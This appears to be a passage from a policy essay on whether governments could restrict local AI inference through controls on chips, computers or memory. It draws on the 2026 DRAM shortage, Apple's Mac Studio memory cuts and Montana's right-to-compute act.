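Most PCs and servers are even more open. They come from many manufacturers, and their owners can usually turn off the start-up check or approve their own software. Many run Linux, which anyone may modify, so a user could remove a control and rebuild the operating system. To prevent this, governments would have to require locked start-up on all new machines and stop owners from choosing their operating system. Cloud companies, universities and businesses that maintain their own versions of Linux would then need someone's approval for every change.

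Controls would therefore be strongest on the devices that run the weakest models. An iPhone usually runs models of about 3 or 4 billion parameters. The machines that can hold models with hundreds of billions of parameters are nearly all Macs, workstations and servers, where the owner ultimately decides what software runs.

Computers that people already own would be a further problem. Aarne and Petrie consider it impractical to recall existing consumer GPUs, and conclude that limits on new ones would probably do little to stop malicious users. The same reasoning applies even more strongly to general-purpose machines, because Americans already own tens of millions of PCs and Macs with AI hardware, and many will work for years.

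Aarne and Petrie suggest a cheaper approach for new consumer chips. Governments could put a small tax on chips that run any software or have very fast network connections, and exempt those that work more like game consoles. Most buyers would then choose restricted chips, and unrestricted ones would become rarer and harder to stockpile. This might work for gaming cards, since many buyers use them only for games. It suits CPUs less well, because people buy computers to run software of their choice.

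### The dispute over general-purpose computers

The writer Cory Doctorow described this problem in *The Coming War on General Computation*, a 2011 talk in Berlin. He argued that nobody knows how to build a computer that runs every program except the ones somebody dislikes. The closest substitute, he said, is an ordinary computer with added software that monitors the owner and blocks some commands. Doctorow was talking mainly about copyright, but he expected other industries and governments to demand similar restrictions.

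Inference fits the argument well because it consists of multiplication, addition and reading memory, which nearly every program does. Locked phones and game consoles are only a partial counterexample. Companies have sold these restricted computers to hundreds of millions of people, but the devices work by allowing only approved programs, not by recognizing a forbidden calculation. A government could require PCs to work the same way, but they would no longer be general-purpose computers in Doctorow's sense.

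Most researchers who favor hardware controls do not want to extend them to ordinary hardware. Sastry and colleagues would limit the controls to industrial-scale computing and use the most powerful systems to prepare defenses before similar abilities reach ordinary hardware. Aarne and Petrie likewise argue that it is enough to govern the most advanced models at any given time, because whoever has the most computing power will stay ahead and can protect others. Open-weight models now trail the best closed ones by about four months on average, so defenders would have to work quickly. They would also have to apply what they learn, for example by fixing the software flaws their models find.

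In *Local AI Governance* (2025), Bahrad Sokhansanj argues that the usual safeguards fail once users control the code, and that regulators cannot see what happens on private computers. The paper recommends tools for tracing the origin of AI-generated content, safe environments that users can configure, oversight by open-source communities, and legal protection for developers who follow good practice. These measures require no changes to processors. They would help people who want to use local models responsibly but offer little protection against someone who ignores them, so they would have to work alongside ordinary law enforcement.

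Some American legislators want to protect private computing by law. Montana passed the first "right to compute" act in April 2025. It lets state and local governments restrict the private ownership or lawful use of computing resources only if the restriction is demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling public interest. Under the act, such interests include protection against fraud and deepfakes. The act also requires a risk management policy for critical infrastructure controlled by an AI system.

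The act was still law in Montana in 2026, when the legislature had no regular session to amend it. Legislators in New Hampshire and Ohio introduced similar measures in 2025, and the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group that drafts bills for states, published a model version.

A memory cap or a mandatory start-up lock would be hard to defend under Montana's test, since either would mostly affect people who never run a language model. A control on data-center chips would be easier to defend. But the act does not bind the federal government, which sets export rules and could override state law with its own chip requirements. In practice, the act mainly stops Montana and its cities from imposing such controls.

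### The case for partial control

Supporters of hardware controls can reply that a control need not cover every machine to be useful. Ansari argues similarly in an April survey that a chip's tamper protection only has to make cheating more expensive than compliance for companies and criminal groups, and leave evidence for inspectors to find if a government cheats. A rule could likewise exempt personal computers and still make large operations harder, because it takes more than 50 M5 Ultra Macs to match the arithmetic speed of one server with eight H100s. Someone who bought enough Macs to replace many such servers would attract attention.

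Distributors could also provide partial control without any change to processors. Most people get local models through a few applications and one main website. If those services refused to distribute a particularly dangerous model, fewer people would run it, though determined users could find a copy elsewhere.

The case for controls built into chips is strongest for activities that need a lot of computing power, such as training a leading model or running tens of thousands of agents. It is much weaker for someone who needs only one model and a few million tokens. Controls on data-center chips would not affect a person running that model on a personal computer, and extending the controls to personal computers would burden millions of other people.

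Scher and Thiergart suggest acting earlier, by keeping a dangerous model's weights inside a few closely guarded data centers, where inspectors could monitor every copy. They say this may be the only chance to monitor inference. The chance ends once someone publishes or steals the weights.

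## The memory shortage of 2026 and its effect on local machines

For several months in 2026, a memory shortage had an effect similar to a government limit on the memory in personal computers, which no government has imposed. Between March and May, Apple stopped selling all Mac Studios with more than 96 GB of memory, although it still sold the same processors with less. The shortage gives some idea of what would happen if a government restricted memory instead of GPUs.

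### Why data centers and laptops compete for memory

Phones, laptops, servers and graphics cards all use DRAM, the chips that hold programs and data while a processor works on them. Three companies make nearly all of it. *Rapid Contract Price Surge Drives 1Q26 DRAM Industry Up 81% QoQ* (2026), from DRAMeXchange, a price tracker owned by the research firm TrendForce, gives Samsung 38.5% of worldwide DRAM revenue in the first quarter, SK hynix 28.8% and Micron 22.4%.

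These companies can shift production toward whichever kind of DRAM pays best, and data centers pay more than laptop makers. AI companies now want ordinary memory as well as the stacked memory that sits beside data-center GPUs, because AI agents do much of their work on ordinary CPU servers, which use the same DDR5 as PCs. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* cites figures from Counterpoint, another research firm, showing that stacked memory's share of DRAM revenue fell in the third quarter because sales of ordinary memory grew faster.

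Supply could not keep up with demand, partly because new factories take a long time to build. In the third quarter, DRAM revenue was 369% higher than a year earlier, but the amount of memory sold had grown only about 4%, so the average price per bit had risen about 4.5-fold.

TrendForce tracks contract prices, which large customers negotiate with memory makers. The figures for the second half of the year come from Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026).

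| Quarter of 2026 | Change in contract price of ordinary DRAM | Type of figure |
|---|---|---|
| First | up 93% to 98% | survey |
| Second | up 58% to 63% | forecast |
| Third | up 13% to 18% | estimate |
| Fourth | up 10% to 15% | forecast |

The increases compound. Even the low end of each range gives nearly a fourfold rise in a year:

1.93 × 1.58 × 1.13 × 1.10 ≈ 3.8

Phone makers faced similar price increases. TrendForce's *Mobile DRAM Contract Prices Continue Rising in 2Q26, Pressuring Smartphone Production* (2026) estimated that the contract price of LPDDR4X, an older kind of phone memory, rose by at least 70% to 75% in the second quarter.

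Cloud companies paid these prices too, but they had far more money to spend. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimated that memory and storage chips would take up 47% of the largest cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that it was "quite terrible" for so much of the world's limited DRAM to sit in personal computers. After a backlash, he said this had been taken out of context.

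### Apple's changes to the Mac Studio

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | The M3 Ultra Mac Studio goes on sale, at $9,499 with 512 GB |
| March 2026 | Apple withdraws the 512 GB option and raises the price of the 256 GB upgrade from $1,600 to $2,000 |
| May 2026 | Apple withdraws the 256 GB option, leaving a maximum of 96 GB |
| June 2026 | Apple raises the M3 Ultra's starting price by $1,300, to $5,299 |
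| August 2026 | Apple announces the M5 Ultra |
| September 2026 | The M5 Ultra reaches buyers with up to 256 GB |
| October 2026 | Apple takes orders for the 512 GB version, at $22,299 |

Apple made the March change without announcing it (MacRumors, *Mac Studio 512GB RAM Option Disappears Amid Global DRAM Shortage*). The May cuts also affected the Mac mini, whose maximum memory fell from 64 GB to 48 GB. The cheaper M4 model lost its 32 GB option (MacRumors, *Apple Cuts More Mac Studio and Mac Mini RAM Options*, 2026). The June price increases covered most Macs and iPads, and Apple blamed them on a memory shortage caused by the AI boom (Ortutay, *Apple blames inflationary effect of AI for price hikes*, 2026).

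The 512 GB version became available to order again on schedule. Miller (2026), in *Apple reveals pricing for Mac Studio with 512GB of RAM*, reported on October 28 that Apple estimated new orders would arrive between late November and early December. New 512 GB Macs were therefore unavailable for more than eight months, and the new model cost $12,800 more than its predecessor.

Most of the difference comes from the price of memory. Going from 96 GB to 512 GB cost $4,000 on the M3 Ultra and $15,500 on the M5 Ultra. TechRadar calculates that the price per gigabyte rose from $9.62 to $37.26, or 3.9 times, which roughly matches the rise in the wider market. The last 256 GB is the most expensive, at about $45 per gigabyte, compared with $25 for the step from 96 GB to 256 GB. The densest memory chips are reportedly especially scarce, which may explain this, but Apple doesn't publish its component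 costs, so some of the increase could be extra profit.

Memory was not the only cause of the Mac shortage. *Apple raises Mac Mini's starting price to $799* (Welch and Gurman, 2026) reports that Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive, mainly blamed the shortage on limited factory capacity for advanced processors. He also said that customers had taken to the Mac mini and Mac Studio for AI faster than Apple expected. A lack of processors could explain long waits for every model, but not why Apple kept selling the M3 Ultra with 96 GB while withdrawing the versions with more memory, since all of them used the same chip. Scarce memory is the more likely reason for those withdrawals.

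### Waiting times and resale prices

Higher prices did not clear the queue. Tom's Hardware's *Apple quietly axes 128GB Mac Studio amid supply constraints* listed Apple's delivery estimates in May:

| Computer | Memory | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Mac Studio | 64 GB | 6 to 7 weeks |
| Mac Studio | 36 GB or 96 GB | 9 to 10 weeks |
| Mac mini | 16 GB | 3 to 4 weeks |
| Mac mini | 24 GB or 48 GB | 10 to 12 weeks |
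| MacBook Pro | 48 GB or more | 1 to 2 weeks |
| MacBook Air | 32 GB | 2 to 3 weeks |
| MacBook Air | up to 24 GB | readily available |

In each line of computers, the versions with the least memory were usually the easiest to get. Tom's Hardware links part of the demand to OpenClaw, a popular program for running AI agents. Many of its users wanted a small computer with a lot of memory, so the people competing for these Macs included buyers that a control on local inference would target.

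Used machines sold for more than they had cost new. The listing *Mac Studio 2025* on the resale site Swappa shows a 256 GB M3 Ultra marked as sold at $8,500, and another listing shows one at $8,239. Each would have cost about $6,000 new in 2025. The seller of the cheaper one had bought it that April and used it only for ordinary office work. High prices gave owners like this one a reason to sell to people who had more use for the memory.

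Other resale figures are weaker evidence. Saleem reported in *Apple M3 Ultra-Based Mac Studio Devices* that used 512 GB machines were selling for as much as $25,000, but the source was a social media post that apparently showed asking prices. TechRepublic's *Apple’s $599 Mac mini Sells Out, Resurfaces on eBay Above Retail* found the basic Mac mini listed at about $700 to $979, but that model had only 16 GB of memory.

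Hively (2026) reported in *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem* that scarce DRAM had also driven up GPU prices, so buying a graphics card instead was not a cheap alternative. If only discrete GPUs were restricted, buyers could turn to Macs and servers, but a memory shortage affects all of them.

### The cost of holding a model

A standard DDR5 chip stores 16 gigabits, or 2 GB. Its contract price rose from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026, according to figures that TechRadar quotes from Fortune. That is an increase from $4.35 to $24 per gigabyte, and it allows a rough estimate of what it costs to hold a model's weights:

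memory cost = parameters × bits per weight ÷ 8 × price per byte

| Model | Size of weights (GB) | Memory cost, October 2025 | Memory cost, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-billion-parameter model, 4.5 bits | 4.5 | $20 | $108 |
| 30-billion-parameter mixture of experts, 4.5 bits | 17 | $74 | $410 |
| gpt-oss-120b, 4-bit | 67 | $290 | $1,600 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 4.5 bits | 377 | $1,640 | $9,050 |
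| DeepSeek-R1, 8.5 bits | 713 | $3,100 | $17,100 |

These figures cover only the chips, not the finished modules or the seller's margin. Large customers may also pay less, since Counterpoint's average for all DRAM was about $15 per gigabyte. Even so, the shortage added less than $100 to the cost of the memory needed to hold a small model, and thousands of dollars for a very large one. Matthew Carrigan paid $3,400 for the 768 GB in the two-processor server that ran DeepSeek-R1. At the September price, the chips alone would cost about $18,400, three times what the whole machine cost.

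Expensive memory makes quantization more valuable. Going from 8.5 to 4.5 bits per weight on DeepSeek-R1 saved about $1,460 in memory in 2025 and about $8,050 in 2026. Streaming weights from an SSD also becomes more attractive, although it is slow and storage became more expensive too. Evertiq reports that PC makers were fitting smaller SSDs to save money, which leaves less room for a 200 GB model.

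Prices and delivery estimates do not show how many people switched to smaller models, but we can work out what those who did would have lost. TechRepublic's *Apple's Mac Studio Memory Limits Narrow Its AI Workstation Pitch* (2026) notes that a 96 GB Mac can still run coding assistants, smaller models and some larger ones after quantization. gpt-oss-120b fits in 96 GB, but Qwen3-235B, which scored five or six points higher on the Stanford study's tests with reference answers, does not. The loss on long agent tasks may have been greater. Buyers who needed more memory had a few other choices, such as the 128 GB MacBook Pro, which Apple continued to sell (Sohail, *Apple's Local LLM Revenue To Suffer Major Hit*).

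People who already owned a 512 GB Mac could do more with it during the shortage, because developers kept releasing better open-weight models that fit in the same memory.

### Memory as a deliberate control point

A government that wanted to limit local inference could try to produce such a shortage on purpose. None of the main proposals for chip controls would ration ordinary memory. The closest is the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, under which a cluster's accelerator memory helps determine whether inspectors should monitor it. US export rules cover stacked memory but not the kinds in PCs and phones. The case for rationing ordinary memory is therefore an inference from the shortage.

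Limiting memory would have two advantages over limiting arithmetic speed. Memory determines which models a machine can hold, so a limit on it would cover large Macs and CPU servers that the export rules miss. Memory also has few makers, and the three largest are in South Korea and the United States, which are allies. During a shortage, these companies could refuse some customers without losing revenue because others would buy the same chips.

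But a memory maker cannot tell what a chip will be used for. A 512 GB computer needs 256 of the standard 2 GB chips, and the same chips could go into 32 ordinary laptops with 16 GB each, so a control would have to apply to finished computers. That would be easy for Macs, because Apple decides how much memory each one has and owners cannot add more. In 2026, Apple ended sales of its 512 GB Mac within a day. A control would be harder to apply to most desktop PCs and servers, because they have slots for standard memory modules, and Carrigan's server needed none larger than 32 GB. Users can also link several smaller computers, as they do to run Muse Spark Open on four 256 GB Macs.

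The limit would also have to be very low. gpt-oss-20b fits in 16 GB of memory and scored less than nine points below Qwen3-235B in the Stanford tests. A limit of 64 GB per computer would rule out most of the large models but still allow gpt-oss-20b and mixture-of-experts models of 30 billion parameters. As small models improve, a fixed limit would allow more capable models each year. Lowering it to 8 GB would stop most of these smaller models but make new computers much worse at ordinary work.

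A tax would avoid the need for a fixed limit, and the shortage gives a rough idea of what a tax would do. The price of DDR5 rose by nearly $20 per gigabyte, yet buyers waited months for high-memory Macs. PC and phone shipments fell by about 20%, and high memory prices were a major cause. Most PC and phone customers had no plans to run a language model. A tax on only the largest machines would spare them, but it would still affect video studios, database operators and scientists.

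China could limit the effect of any control by the United States and its allies. About 8% of DRAM revenue goes to companies other than the three leading makers and the Taiwanese companies that DRAMeXchange lists. Most of that 8% probably goes to CXMT, China's main memory maker. Its chips, even if slower or more expensive, would be enough for a great many local machines.

The shortage also shifted computing power away from personal computers and toward data centers. High memory prices made large models harder to run at home, while data centers bought the memory and kept expanding. Most AI governance proposals would have the opposite effect, because they focus on large data centers and leave personal computers alone. A deliberate control on personal computers would shift computing power the same way the shortage did, unless it also limited data centers.

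A government would gain little from such a control soon, because forecasters expect memory to stay expensive. Han (2026), in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*, reports that industry sources expect supply from the leading makers to shrink by 30% to 50% over the next two to three quarters. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* forecasts smaller price increases throughout 2027, but no fall. Herbst (2026), in *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad*, reports that the chief executive of Team Group, a Taiwanese maker of memory modules, expects the worst to last until mid-2027 and doubts that supply will match demand before late 2028. Team Group benefits when customers expect prices to rise, so its forecast deserves some caution. If it is right, a limit introduced in 2027 would, for more than a year, restrict computers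 that few people could afford anyway.
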